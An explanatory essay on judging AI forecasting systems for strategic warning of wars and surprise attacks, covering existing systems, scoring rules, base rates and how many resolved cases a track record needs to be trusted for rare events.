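# Track records and trust in AI warning of wars, surprise attacks and other rare strategic events

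## Strategic warning, AI forecasters and what a track record is

Strategic warning is notice of a possible war, attack or other major shock, given to decision-makers early enough for them to act. Intelligence analysts usually give it to heads of government, ministers and military commanders. *Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, 2025) explains that enough warning gives a government time to try to deter the attacker, negotiate, move resources, strengthen alliances or ready its defences. The paper's examples of events that American policymakers want early warning of include Chinese troops moving in the Taiwan Strait and a North Korean nuclear launch at Seoul. These are rare strategic events, meaning wars, surprise attacks or catastrophes with few or no precedents.

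Several AI systems now estimate the probability of such events, or of the smaller conflicts around them. People gave strategic warning long before these systems existed, and the ways it failed are relevant to what a machine could improve.

### Why surprise recurs

The classic study is Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962). It separates signals, the evidence that points to a particular danger, from noise, the much larger mass of evidence that is irrelevant or points somewhere else. In 1941 American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic cipher. That September, Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to report where in Pearl Harbor the warships lay. After the attack this request looks like part of a plan, but at the time Tokyo was also collecting reports on ships at other ports, and a good deal of evidence pointed correctly to Japanese moves in Southeast Asia.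 The US Navy's war warning to its Pacific commanders on November 27 named the Philippines, the Thai or Kra peninsula and Borneo as the likely targets. Wohlstetter argues that the Americans had plenty of relevant material but too much irrelevant material around it. The signals look obvious afterwards because we then know which evidence was relevant.

The political scientist Richard Betts was more pessimistic in "Analysis, War, and Decision: Why Intelligence Failures Are Inevitable" (1978). He argued that in the best-known failures, the leaders who received the intelligence made the crucial mistake most often, the analysts sometimes, and the people who collected the information seldom. The evidence in such cases is ambiguous, so leaders tend to interpret it according to what they already believe. Every remedy also has a drawback. A more sensitive warning system produces more false alarms, and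 after enough of them people stop reacting. An official devil's advocate becomes a ritual that everyone can ignore.

A machine that reads everything might well help with Wohlstetter's problem, but it is less clear whether it would help with Betts's. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise*, Brenner (2026) expects AI to improve short-term political forecasting but not to eliminate strategic surprise. Some of the reasons concern data: secrets that nobody collects, corrupted data, legal limits, classification barriers, and adversaries' AI systems feeding in false material. Others are the same as Betts's, since leaders can misread or politicise a machine's output as easily as an analyst's. But the claim that surprise will never disappear is a weak argument against AI forecasting, because a system that halved the number of surprises would still be very useful. Neither Betts nor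 Brenner gives grounds for saying how far the number could fall.

### The systems on offer

The oldest kind is the statistical conflict model, which looks for patterns that preceded past violence. The Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), run by the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University, is probably the best documented. According to PRIO (2025), it uses open datasets on past violence, social and economic conditions, climate, geography and political institutions to produce monthly forecasts of deaths in armed conflict for up to three years ahead. PRIO's *VIEWS* page also lists forecasts of the probability that violence will pass a set threshold, for whole countries and for squares 55 kilometres across in Africa and the Middle East. The UN Development Programme and the EU's diplomatic service use the system.

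In late 2025 VIEWS forecast 28,300 battle deaths in Ukraine in 2026, 7,700 in Palestine and Israel, and 4,300 in Sudan. The Ukraine forecast was less than half of the 59,600 deaths already recorded there in 2025. One reason it is so low is that it averages over possible futures, including some in which the war stops. PRIO also says that the forecasts tend to err on the conservative side. As evidence of accuracy, it reports that VIEWS correctly identified seven of the ten deadliest countries in 2024 and six of ten in 2023. But wars tend to continue, so the previous year's list might have done about as well, and PRIO's announcement doesn't include that comparison. Strategic warning is mostly concerned with onset, meaning the outbreak of a new conflict rather than the continuation of an existing one.

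CAST, a model from the conflict-data organisation ACLED, predicts organised political violence up to six months ahead. The Economist's *AI models are being used to predict conflict*, from May 2026, describes how some 150 researchers around the world record riots, crackdowns, gang fights and military attacks. CAST combines their records with indicators such as infant mortality and peace talks to forecast the number of events of each type by place and month. For example, it correctly forecast two battles, four attacks on civilians and no bombings in the Brazilian state of Ceará in July 2023. UN agencies and the Dutch foreign ministry use CAST.

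Integrated Strategic Forecasting (ISF) is a method from the American think-tank RAND that combines probability forecasts with scenario planning. RAND describes it as a "hybrid methodology" and does not call it an AI system. Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman describe the steps in *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*. Planners agree on an issue and write scenarios for it. They identify the forces that drive each scenario and the signs that would show it coming, then turn those signs into narrow questions with definite answers. A crowd of forecasters puts probabilities on the questions. The planners feed the forecasts back into the scenarios, brief policymakers, and start again. RAND's worked example begins with the likelihood that Russia will invade Latvia, Estonia or Lithuania by 2027. One of its sub-questions is how long Russia would need to rebuild its armoured forces after the fighting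 in Ukraine ends.

The Economist tried out the ISF, an AI forecasting system completed in February 2026. It is unclear how much of the crowd method the system automates. The magazine asked whether Iran was heading for a popular uprising. The system gave a 20% chance that the regime would collapse or be replaced by another by the end of 2026, a bolder estimate than many experts would offer. It had no classified intelligence, and nobody vetted its inputs and outputs, although people normally do so when a government agency commissions a forecast. The estimate doesn't quite answer the magazine's question, because a coup could replace the regime without an uprising, and an uprising could fail.

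Language-model forecasters are the newest kind. *Design sketches* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, describes how such a tool would work and says a basic version is already within reach. The user asks a question in ordinary words, such as whether there will be a war over Taiwan. The model turns this into one or more precise questions, each with a date and criteria for a yes or no answer. It looks up how often comparable events have happened, searches for current information, estimates a probability, and explains the result, including any difference between the precise questions and what the user meant. Forethought rates current systems as comparable to strong human forecasters.

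Unlike VIEWS and CAST, which can forecast only the quantities their builders chose and had data on, language models will give a probability for anything, including events that have never occurred. Forethought counts this among the unsolved problems: calibration is inconsistent, the models often fail to recognise when a question lies outside their training, and past frequencies help least with some of the questions that matter most.

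Balakrishnan and colleagues wrote the most thorough public assessment of the field, which the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think-tank, and the Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), in Britain, published jointly in April 2025. They reviewed three years of literature, looked at commercial tools, and interviewed officials, academics and people in the industry. They concluded that no AI system could then reliably and consistently predict geopolitical flashpoints. They sorted the existing models by output. Scores for a country's political instability are claimed to look up to two years ahead. Forecasts of an uncertain outcome in an expected event, such as an election, reach months ahead according to the report's table but only weeks according to its text. Models that predict where something will happen work over days, or a few weeks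 at most.

Two obstacles stood out. The first was a lack of data. Most collections of conflict cases held a few dozen entries, or hundreds at best, and the researchers would have liked tens of thousands. The second was that wars and coups depend on the decisions of individuals, who may be impulsive or deceptive, and whose thinking even good classified intelligence often fails to reveal. The researchers therefore recommended a more modest use of AI, to track the conditions that make a conflict likely and work out what might follow after a shock, but not to predict the day a conflict starts.

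SCSP's *Applying AI to Strategic Warning* page still presents the 2025 report unrevised, and neither body appears to have published a successor. Language-model forecasters have improved much since April 2025, so the finding is poor evidence of what the best systems can do today. The two obstacles are less dated, because a stronger model does not increase the number of surprise attacks in the historical record.

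### Scoring a forecaster

A track record is a forecaster's past forecasts compared with what then happened. It is made up of resolved cases, which are forecasts that can be scored because their outcomes are known. RAND keeps an archive of one from the crowd-forecasting programme it closed in 2026, in which 3,433 people made 200,901 forecasts on 409 questions. Of those questions, 298 have scores. The Iran forecast will become a resolved case when 2026 ends, provided that someone has defined what counts as a replaced regime.

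A record of this kind grows only as fast as outcomes become known. A backtest is a quicker substitute that tests a forecaster on past events using only information available beforehand. For language models, a major risk is leakage, where information about the outcome reaches the model that is supposed to forecast it. For example, a model trained on text from 2023 can't be fairly tested on whether it would have predicted the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022.

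The simplest score is a count. Imagine a system that covers 100 countries for ten years and each year either issues a warning of attack for a country or stays silent. That makes 1,000 country-years. Suppose attacks came in ten of them, and the results were these (all the numbers are invented):

| | Attack | No attack | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warning | 8 | 99 | 107 |
| No warning | 2 | 891 | 893 |
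| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The hit rate is the share of real attacks that the system warned of, which here is 8 out of 10, or 80%. The false-alarm rate is the share of quiet periods in which it gave a warning, which here is 99 out of 990, or 10%. Silence is an all-clear when people take it to mean that no attack is coming, and two all-clears were wrong in this case.

Some of the 99 warnings in the "no attack" column may have been self-defeating, meaning that they prompted action that stopped the predicted attack. Distinguishing these from false alarms would require knowing what would have happened if nobody had given the warning or acted on it, which nobody can observe.

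The bottom row of the table gives the base rate, which is how often events of a given kind happen in a given period. Here it is ten attacks in 1,000 country-years, or 1% a year. In real cases it is hard to decide which events count as the same kind. RAND's question about the Baltic states is an example. Russia has not invaded any of them since they regained independence in 1991, so one base rate is zero. On a common count it has invaded other neighbours three times in that period (Georgia in 2008, Ukraine in 2014 and again in 2022), which comes to nearly 9% a year for an attack on some neighbour. It has never invaded a NATO member, and the Baltic states belong to NATO, so a third base rate is also zero. All three counts are accurate, but a forecaster could start from zero or nearly 9% depending on which one they use.

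A warning then moves the forecaster away from the starting point, and the likelihood ratio says how far. It is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is under one hypothesis than under another. In the table, a warning has a probability of 80% if an attack is coming and 10% if not, so its likelihood ratio is 8. The rule for updating works on odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

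A base rate of 1% means odds of 1 to 99. A warning with a likelihood ratio of 8 raises the odds to 8 to 99, a probability of 8/107, or about 7.5%, as the top row of the table shows. The absence of a warning has a likelihood ratio of 20% divided by 90%, or about 0.22, and lowers the probability from 1% to about 0.2%.

Wohlstetter's argument can be restated in terms of likelihood ratios, with noise as evidence whose ratio is close to one. Tokyo's question about the ships in Pearl Harbor was very probable if Japan planned to attack them, but also fairly probable if Japan was only spying on harbours, as it was doing elsewhere. If the two probabilities were, say, 90% and 45%, the question doubled the odds of a planned attack relative to spying, which would raise a small prior probability only slightly.

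Most modern forecasters state a probability instead of a yes or no. The usual measure of their accuracy is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Some forecasting platforms use a version that doubles every score. The 20% forecast that the Iranian regime will fall in 2026 scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 if the regime falls and (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 if it survives.

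The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster expects the best score by stating its true probability. Say a forecaster believes the chance is q and announces p. Its expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term is smallest, at zero, when p equals q, and the second does not depend on the forecast announced. If a forecaster's estimate is 20% and it announces 20%, its expected score is 0.16. If it announces 5% instead to avoid looking alarmist, its expected score is 0.1825, which is worse.

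The logarithmic score is also proper. It is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, so it is zero for a perfect forecast and negative for any other. The 20% forecast scores ln 0.2 = −1.61 if the regime falls and ln 0.8 = −0.22 if it survives. A forecaster that gave 0% to an event that then happened would score minus infinity, and its average score would stay at minus infinity however good its later forecasts were.

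The difference between two forecasts' logarithmic scores is the logarithm of their likelihood ratio, which is the probability one forecast gave to the actual outcome divided by the probability the other gave it. If the 20% forecast is compared with a sceptic's 5% and the regime falls, the ratio is 0.20/0.05, or 4, in favour of the 20% forecast. If the regime survives, the ratio is 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19, in the sceptic's favour. Survival, the likelier outcome, would therefore produce only a small difference between their scores.

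Calibration, finally, is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a forecaster gave 10% to each of 200 events and about 20 of them happened, it is well calibrated at 10%. Calibration is necessary for taking a probability at face value, but it isn't enough to make a forecaster useful for warning. In the invented table, a forecaster that said 1% for every country in every year would be perfectly calibrated but would never have singled out a danger. Calibration is also a property of a set of forecasts, not of a single one. Calling the 20% for Iran well calibrated therefore describes the system's other 20% forecasts, which may have been about elections or oil prices.

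### What it would mean to trust a warning

Forethought hopes that trust in such tools will rest on their track records. People come to trust weather forecasts this way, and a large advantage is that nobody needs to understand how the forecaster works. But a track record shows only how a forecaster does on average, and a government facing a possible attack has to judge a single warning. Trust here means justified reliance on that particular warning or all-clear. The system in the table was right in 899 of 1,000 country-years, but an attack followed only about one in thirteen of its warnings.

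The warning can still be useful. A precaution that costs C and would avert a loss of L if the attack came is worth taking when the probability of attack is above C/L. If the precaution costs a twentieth of the loss, the threshold is 5%, so it is not worth taking at the base rate of 1% but becomes so after a warning raises the probability to 7.5%. Relying on the warning means basing this kind of decision on it.

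The systems only advise the people who make decisions. Balakrishnan and colleagues want analysts to use the outputs as data points. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) likewise presents forecasting as a support for analysts' established methods, not a replacement. A person who reviews the outputs can catch a blunder. But a decision-maker who follows the system only when its forecasts match the analysts' gets very little from it, and one who sometimes follows it against their judgment needs a reason to.

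The question is whether a track record can supply that reason when the event happens once in decades or has never happened. The record would have to establish both the false-alarm rate and the hit rate. If the true false-alarm rate in the example were 20% instead of 10%, a warning would raise the probability only to about 4%, and the precaution would no longer be worth taking. An all-clear depends more on the hit rate. A standing precaution that costs one two-hundredth of the loss is worth keeping when the probability of an attack is above 0.5%. With a hit rate of 80%, the absence of a warning lowers the probability to 0.2%, and a government could reasonably drop the precaution. With a hit rate of 40%, the probability falls only to nearly 0.7%, and dropping the precaution would be a mistake. Years without attacks are enough to estimate the false-alarm rate, at least roughly, but the hit rate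 can be estimated only if attacks occur.

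## How many resolved cases a record would need

Suppose a government wants to be 95% confident that its warning system misses fewer than 10% of attacks. A system that missed exactly 10% would catch n attacks in a row with probability 0.9ⁿ. This probability first drops below 5% at 29 attacks, since 0.9²⁸ is 0.052 and 0.9²⁹ is 0.047. The government would therefore need to see its system catch 29 attacks in a row.

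The figure of 29 attacks assumes the system misses none. If it misses one, it needs 46 attacks to support the same claim, and if it misses two, it needs 61. Good systems will also often fail this test. A system with a true miss rate of only 5% has a 23% chance of catching 29 attacks in a row.

There is a handy rule for perfect runs of any length. After n trials without a failure, the highest failure rate p that is still compatible with the run, at 95% confidence, satisfies

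(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Ten attacks caught in a row are therefore consistent with a miss rate of up to 30% by this approximation, or 26% if we solve the equation exactly.

The invented system in the previous section caught eight attacks out of ten and gave 99 false alarms in 990 quiet years. At 95% confidence, its false-alarm rate is between about 8% and 12%, but its hit rate could be anywhere from 44% to 97%. The standing precaution in that example cost one two-hundredth of the loss, and dropping it after an all-clear makes sense only if the hit rate is above about 55%. Eight out of ten is not enough to establish that. Six out of six would have been enough, because a system with a 55% hit rate has only a 2.8% chance of catching all six. The number of cases a record needs therefore depends on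 the decision, and a handful is enough for some decisions.

Even a small number of wars can take decades to occur. The Correlates of War dataset, the standard list, has 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths. Clauset (2019) reports in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* that a new one began every 1.91 years on average. At that rate, 29 wars would take about 55 years. Clauset calls a war large if it is in the deadliest quarter, with at least 26,625 battle deaths. From 1940 to 2003, a large war began every 12.8 years on average, so 29 large wars would take about 370 years.

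### Telling 3% from 1%

Quiet years also count a little when a forecaster states probabilities, which might seem to make records accumulate faster.

Imagine two forecasters who put the yearly probability of war between two particular states at 3% and 1%, and suppose that 3% is right. In a year with a war, the likelihood ratio is 0.03/0.01, or 3, in favour of the 3% forecaster, and its logarithm is 1.0986. In a year without one, the ratio is 0.97/0.99, or 0.9798. The logarithm of that is −0.0204, a small gain for the 1% forecaster. War comes in 3% of years and peace in the other 97%, so the 3% forecaster's average gain is

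0.03 × 1.0986 − 0.97 × 0.0204 = 0.0330 − 0.0198 = 0.0132 per year

If the years are independent, the yearly gains can be added together. A likelihood ratio of 20 to 1 is a demanding but common standard, and its natural logarithm is 2.996. Dividing that by the yearly gain (0.01316 before rounding) shows that a record would need about 228 years to reach the standard.

Luck makes this worse, because we would expect about seven wars in 228 years but there might easily be four or five. The chance that the ratio has reached 20 to 1 by then is only 53%, and the chance that the record favours the wrong forecaster is 18%.

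The waiting time varies enormously with the size of the disagreement and the rarity of the war:

| True yearly probability | Rival's forecast | Average gain per year | Years to reach 20 to 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1% | 0.144 | 21 |
| 3% | 1% | 0.0132 | 228 |
| 3% | 2% | 0.0022 | 1,352 |
| 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.0013 | 2,308 |

A record can settle a tenfold disagreement about a fairly likely war within one career, but not the disagreements in the other three rows. Even if the standard of evidence were lowered to a ratio of 3 to 1 between the 3% and 1% forecasters, reaching it would take 83 years. Asking the question every month instead of every year doesn't help either. There would be twelve times as many resolved cases, but each would carry about a twelfth of the information, and the wait at the original standard would be 231 years.

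A government would want to settle the disagreement between 3% and 1%, because a precaution that costs 2% of the loss it would prevent is worth taking at 3% but not at 1%.

### Software and self-driving cars

Engineers faced this problem decades ago with machines that are meant to almost never fail. Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, worked through the example of aircraft control software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). If the software must have only a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, its average time to failure is about ten billion hours. One copy would run for more than 1.1 million years on average before it failed. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

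Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar result in a different way. In their analysis, an observer who knows only that a program has run for t hours without failing should give it even odds of running for another t hours without failing. Such an observer would have to see a billion hours without a failure before giving even odds of a billion more. They argued that better statistics could not solve this problem, because there was too little evidence.

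Warning systems don't need a failure rate anywhere near as low as one in a billion, so these figures overstate the difficulty. But Littlewood and Strigini also distinguish between systems that run continuously and systems that act only on demand. Software that flies an aircraft runs continuously, so engineers can measure its failures per hour. A nuclear reactor's emergency shutdown system acts only when something else has gone wrong, so they measure its failures per demand. A warning system's hit rate is also a rate per demand, which makes it harder to establish because quiet years contain no demands.

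Self-driving cars are closer to warning in the reliability people want to demonstrate. In 2013 American drivers killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND report, that driverless cars would have to go 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they are at least as safe. The 3/n rule gives the same figure. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. If deaths occur, as they presumably would, the distances grow. Estimating the death rate to within 20% takes 8.8 billion miles, and reliably detecting that it is 20% below the human rate takes 11 billion, or about 500 years for the same fleet. Injuries are about seventy times more common than deaths, so the injury-free distance needed is only 3.9 million miles.

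Derek Jones, who writes on evidence-based software engineering, asked on a mailing list in December 2025 why Kalra and Paddock assumed only 100 cars. A fleet of 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour a day on 250 days a year, would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking what one can know before allowing cars onto the roads in large numbers. Learning afterwards that the cars were safe is a different and easier problem.

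Jones's point has held up in practice. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had covered more than 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost exactly the failure-free distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated. It reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance. This doesn't settle the question about deaths, because the most severe category in Waymo's public comparison combines deaths with serious injuries. Still, a record that looked out of reach in 2016 largely existed ten years later, because the company could put more cars on more roads. The developers of a warning system can't add cases this way and would have to find them among the wars that happen anyway.

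### A long peace as evidence

The history of war shows how slowly such evidence builds up. There have been few large wars between states since 1945, and many scholars think that nuclear weapons, trade, democracy or international institutions made war less likely. *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2018) tested this against the possibility that the likelihood of war did not change and the world has been lucky.

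For the test, Clauset took the dates on which the 95 wars since 1823 began and gave each war a size drawn at random from the historical list. He repeated this many times to produce simulated histories in which the risk of a large war never changes. In the real history, there were 19 large wars from 1823 to 1939 and only five from 1940 to 2003. But 62% of the simulated histories also contained a stretch of 64 years with five or fewer large wars.

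Clauset then ran the simulation forward to see how long the post-war pattern would have to continue before 95% of the artificial histories were more violent than the real one. It would take about another hundred years, or only a few decades less if there were no large wars at all after 2003.

Other researchers dispute this. According to *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (2019), Spagat and van Weezel compared wars before and after 1945 or 1950 and rejected "no change" for some definitions of a large war. Clauset also accepts that the number depends on how little information the model uses. Nautilus' *Here's Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile* gives a figure of 100 to 140 years, which Clauset says might be lower in a model that included who was fighting, where and why. The result doesn't prove that the risk stayed the same, but it does mean that even if the rate of large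 wars halved worldwide for sixty years, the change can be hard to tell from chance by counting wars. Two forecasters who disagree about whether the long peace is real could therefore both keep respectable records for the rest of their lives.

### Pooling

The best reply is that a forecaster can be judged on many pairs of states. If the 3% and 1% forecasters disagree in the same way about fifty independent pairs, the average gain is fifty times larger, at 0.658 a year. The record then reaches 20 to 1 in 4.6 years instead of 228.

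Pooling is a sound method, and any system that covers the whole world does it automatically. The pairs don't all need to have the same risk of war, because the logarithmic gains can be summed whatever the individual forecasts were. A pooled record may be enough to support a claim about average performance, such as which of two systems is better across many countries.

Assuming fifty pairs at 3% each is unrealistic, however, because they would produce 1.5 wars a year, about three times the historical rate for the entire world. The 228 years were long enough for about seven wars, and a record needs about that many regardless of how many pairs it covers. Seven wars between states occur in about 13 years worldwide, which is still far less than 228, but seven large ones would take nearly 90 years at the post-1940 rate.

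To get more cases than that, we have to count events that resemble the feared war less closely. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) counts 38 wars between states since 1946 and 191 civil wars, so adding the civil wars would make the pool six times larger. But the study found that civil wars tend to calm down once they become very large, while wars between states carry a continuing risk of escalation. A forecaster who had learned from civil wars could therefore be badly wrong about wars between states. However, the year-to-year swings in the intensity of the fighting were statistically indistinguishable between the two, so for some questions the cases may be similar enough to pool.

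The assumption that the cases are similar matters most to a government worried about one particular war. Suppose the 3% forecaster is right about 49 of the fifty pairs, and the 1% forecaster is right about the fiftieth, China and Taiwan. The pooled record would reach 20 to 1 in favour of the 3% forecaster after 4.7 years instead of 4.6. An error about the one case the government cares about would delay the result by only two months, so nobody would notice it. Littlewood and Strigini describe the same difficulty in software. Engineers would like to trust a new program because similar ones worked, but they have no good measure of similarity, and can't say how much a record with automatic landing systems should count for a system that controls the whole flight.

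Pooling also assumes that the outcomes are independent. Wars spread through alliances and rivalries, and Clauset notes considerable evidence that pairs of states don't go to war independently. If the fifty pairs belonged to ten blocs of five, and the pairs in each bloc always went to war together, there would be only ten independent cases a year, and the 4.6 years would become 23.

The forecaster's mistakes can also be linked, even when the wars are not. Software engineers hoped to build very reliable systems by having separate teams write several versions of a program and letting the versions vote. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 such versions and a million test inputs, in which the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are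 harder than others, so a failure by one version makes a failure by the next more likely. Similarly, a warning system that fails because of one government's deception may fail because of several others', and a long run of successes against governments that made no effort to hide their plans would not reveal this. In an example from Butler and Finelli, two versions fail together once in ten million hours, a thousand times the rate that independence implies, yet a century of testing would most likely show no joint failure.

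The calculation also assumes that the world stays the same while the record accumulates. Strigini concedes that such assumptions are normally wrong, but defends the calculation as a best case, because evidence that would be too thin even in an unchanging world is certainly too thin in ours. Developers of self-driving cars can at least check whether their results hold when conditions change. Waymo says that its operating environment changed substantially between two of its analyses, as it added airport service and a larger area around San Francisco, and that the safety results held up. It now has enough miles in Atlanta to test that city separately. Wars between states begin only about once every two years, so a change in military technology or alliances could make the older part of a record irrelevant well before the newer part is large enough to be used on its own.

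Finally, the record has to belong to one forecaster. Developers often replace language models, sometimes within months, and Balakrishnan and colleagues recommend continuously retraining and re-weighting the models used for strategic warning. An outdated model would judge current events poorly, but a new one may have faults that the old one lacked. Littlewood and Strigini argue that the only way to become confident that a software repair has not introduced a new fault seems to be to run the program for a long time and see no failure. Even with the generous fifty pairs, a model that lasts for one year would typically build up a likelihood ratio of only about 2 to 1 before its successor had to start from nothing.

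Perhaps a developer could build a track record even if a single model can't. If a company's last five models were all good, there is some reason to trust the sixth. Littlewood and Strigini put the probability of another success after n successes in a row at (n + 1)/(n + 2) for an observer with no other information. For five models, that is 6/7, or 86%. They think this is probably optimistic, because it treats each new product as another draw from the same process. The estimate also assumes that someone could tell the five earlier models were good, which is hard when wars are rare. Evidence about how a system was built can still add something to its test results, and Bayesian methods can combine the two.

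### What a short record can refute

A short record is much better at showing that a forecaster is wrong than that a forecaster is right. Suppose one forecaster puts the yearly probability of a war at 0.1% and another puts it at 3%. Each quiet year multiplies the odds in favour of the first by 0.999/0.97, or about 1.03, so after twenty quiet years the 0.1% forecaster is ahead by only 1.8 to 1. If war then breaks out, the likelihood ratio for that year is 30 in favour of the 3% forecaster, which puts that forecaster ahead by nearly 17 to 1. It would take about 115 quiet years to offset that one miss.

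A few cases can also cast serious doubt on a claimed hit rate. If a company says that its system catches 95% of attacks, the system should miss two or more of the first three less than 1% of the time, so missing two would be strong evidence against the claim. Far more cases are needed to support a claim, with even a 90% hit rate requiring 29 attacks.

A missed war discredits a forecaster only if the forecaster was confident there would be no war. If the forecasts were 1% and 3%, a war would move the odds between them by a factor of three, about as much as 54 quiet years would move them the other way. That isn't enough to discredit either forecaster. A forecaster who never goes below 3% is therefore hard to discredit, but is also not much use for giving an all-clear.

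Butler and Finelli found the same asymmetry in software. Experiments on programs that fail fairly often can show that a model of software failure is wrong, but can't show that it is right for programs that almost never fail. Similarly, a government choosing among warning systems could use smaller, more common conflicts to reject some of them, such as those that were confidently wrong about a border war, without waiting for a large war. The remaining systems would include both good ones and ones that had not yet faced a difficult case, and more quiet years would do little to tell them apart.

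## What forecast scores fail to register about rare events

Even a score based on thousands of resolved cases can reveal almost nothing about how well a forecaster predicts rare events. Meteorologists learned this from John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps. From March to May 1884, Finley forecast twice a day whether tornadoes would occur in each of 18 districts of the central and eastern United States. According to Murphy's *The Finley Affair* (1996), he warned of tornadoes 100 times, with 28 correct warnings and 72 false alarms. He missed tornadoes on 23 occasions and correctly forecast none on 2,680, so 2,708 of his 2,803 forecasts, or 96.6%, were correct.

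Two months after Finley published, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that a forecaster who never predicted a tornado would have been right 98.2% of the time.

Finley's forecasts did contain information. A tornado followed 28% of the warnings but only 0.9% of the forecasts of no tornado. The hit rate was 54.9% and the false-alarm rate 2.6%, so a warning had a likelihood ratio of 21, compared with 8 for the invented warning system in the first section. But a warning raises the percentage of correct forecasts only if the event is more likely than not to follow, and 28% is well below even odds.

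### The measures devised in reply

Gilbert proposed leaving out the correct forecasts of no tornado. He divided Finley's 28 hits by the 123 occasions on which Finley forecast a tornado or one occurred, which gives 0.228. He then subtracted the number of hits expected from 100 random warnings (100 × 51/2,803, or about 1.8) from both the top and the bottom of the fraction, which lowers the score to 0.216.

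The philosopher C. S. Peirce suggested a different measure that November. He imagined that an infallible forecaster makes some of the forecasts and a random one makes the rest, and asked what share the infallible forecaster would need to make to produce Finley's results. The answer is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, or 0.523.

Stephenson (2000), in *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill*, describes a change to the forecasts that shows the difference between these measures and the percentage correct. Finley gave about twice as many warnings as there were tornadoes. Suppose Finley had tossed a coin after deciding on each warning and withdrawn about half of them:

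| Measure | Finley's forecasts | About half the warnings withdrawn at random | No warnings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Percentage correct | 96.6% | 97.4% | 98.2% |
| Gilbert's ratio | 0.228 | 0.159 | 0 |
| Gilbert's ratio, corrected for chance | 0.216 | 0.150 | 0 |
| Peirce's measure | 0.523 | 0.261 | 0 |

Throwing away warnings at random makes the forecasts worse, yet the percentage correct goes up.

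When events are rare, Peirce's measure gives a hit far more weight than a false alarm. Each hit adds 1/51 to the score and each false alarm subtracts 1/2,752, so one more hit makes up for 53 more false alarms. A forecaster would score best by warning whenever the probability of a tornado was above the base rate of 1.8%. For a war with a base rate of 0.1% a year, the forecaster would score best by warning at any probability above 0.1%. Choosing a measure therefore means choosing how many false alarms a hit is worth, which ought to depend on the consequences of misses and false alarms.

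Gilbert's ratios have the opposite problem. The invented warning system, with an 80% hit rate and a 10% false-alarm rate, scores 8/109, or 0.073, when attacks come in 1% of country-years. If attacks were ten times rarer, it would score 0.008, even though it would be just as good at telling attacks from quiet periods. Ferro and Stephenson (2011), in *Extremal Dependence Indices*, note that traditional measures generally shrink to trivial values as events become rarer, and they propose new measures that do not.

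A better formula can't supply missing cases, however. Stephenson recommends the odds ratio, which multiplies the two kinds of correct forecast and divides by the two kinds of error: (28 × 2,680)/(72 × 23), or about 45. The statistical uncertainty in its logarithm is

√(1/28 + 1/72 + 1/23 + 1/2,680) = 0.31

Most of the uncertainty comes from the hits and misses, and almost none comes from the 2,680 correct forecasts of no tornado. Ten times as many of those forecasts would have left it practically unchanged.

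The mathematician M. H. Doolittle, who devised another measure, thought the real mistake was averaging the success rates of two different kinds of prediction. A modern forecaster's average score has the same weakness if it combines a few questions about wars with hundreds about elections and prices.

### How little an average score changes

Suppose the true yearly probability of a war is 1% and a forecaster estimates it at 0.1%. The error worsens the forecaster's expected Brier score on that question by the squared difference, (0.01 − 0.001)², or 0.000081. A good average score on ordinary forecasting questions is around 0.08, about a thousand times as large. If one question in twenty were like this one, the errors would worsen the forecaster's average by about 0.000004, far too little to affect a ranking.

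The Brier score's average penalty for a wrong forecast depends only on the difference between the forecast and the true probability, so saying 0.1% when the truth is 1% is penalized exactly as much as saying 50.9% when the truth is 50%. Hardly any decision would change between 50% and 50.9%, but a precaution that costs 0.5% of the loss it would prevent is worth keeping at 1% and not at 0.1%.

Even if the war broke out, the two forecasters would receive similar Brier scores, 0.980 for the one who said 1% and 0.998 for the one who said 0.1%. Training a language model to minimise its Brier score would also do very little to correct errors of this kind.

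The logarithmic score is much more sensitive. The expected cost of the same error is

0.01 × ln(0.01/0.001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.999) = 0.0230 − 0.0090 = 0.0141

This penalty is about 87 times the penalty for saying 50.9% instead of 50%. A calibrated forecaster who gave 8.8% to every event would have an average Brier score of 0.08 and an average logarithmic score of −0.30, so the error equals about 5% of the average logarithmic score but only 0.1% of the average Brier score. The logarithmic score is therefore the better choice for a record meant to reflect rare events.

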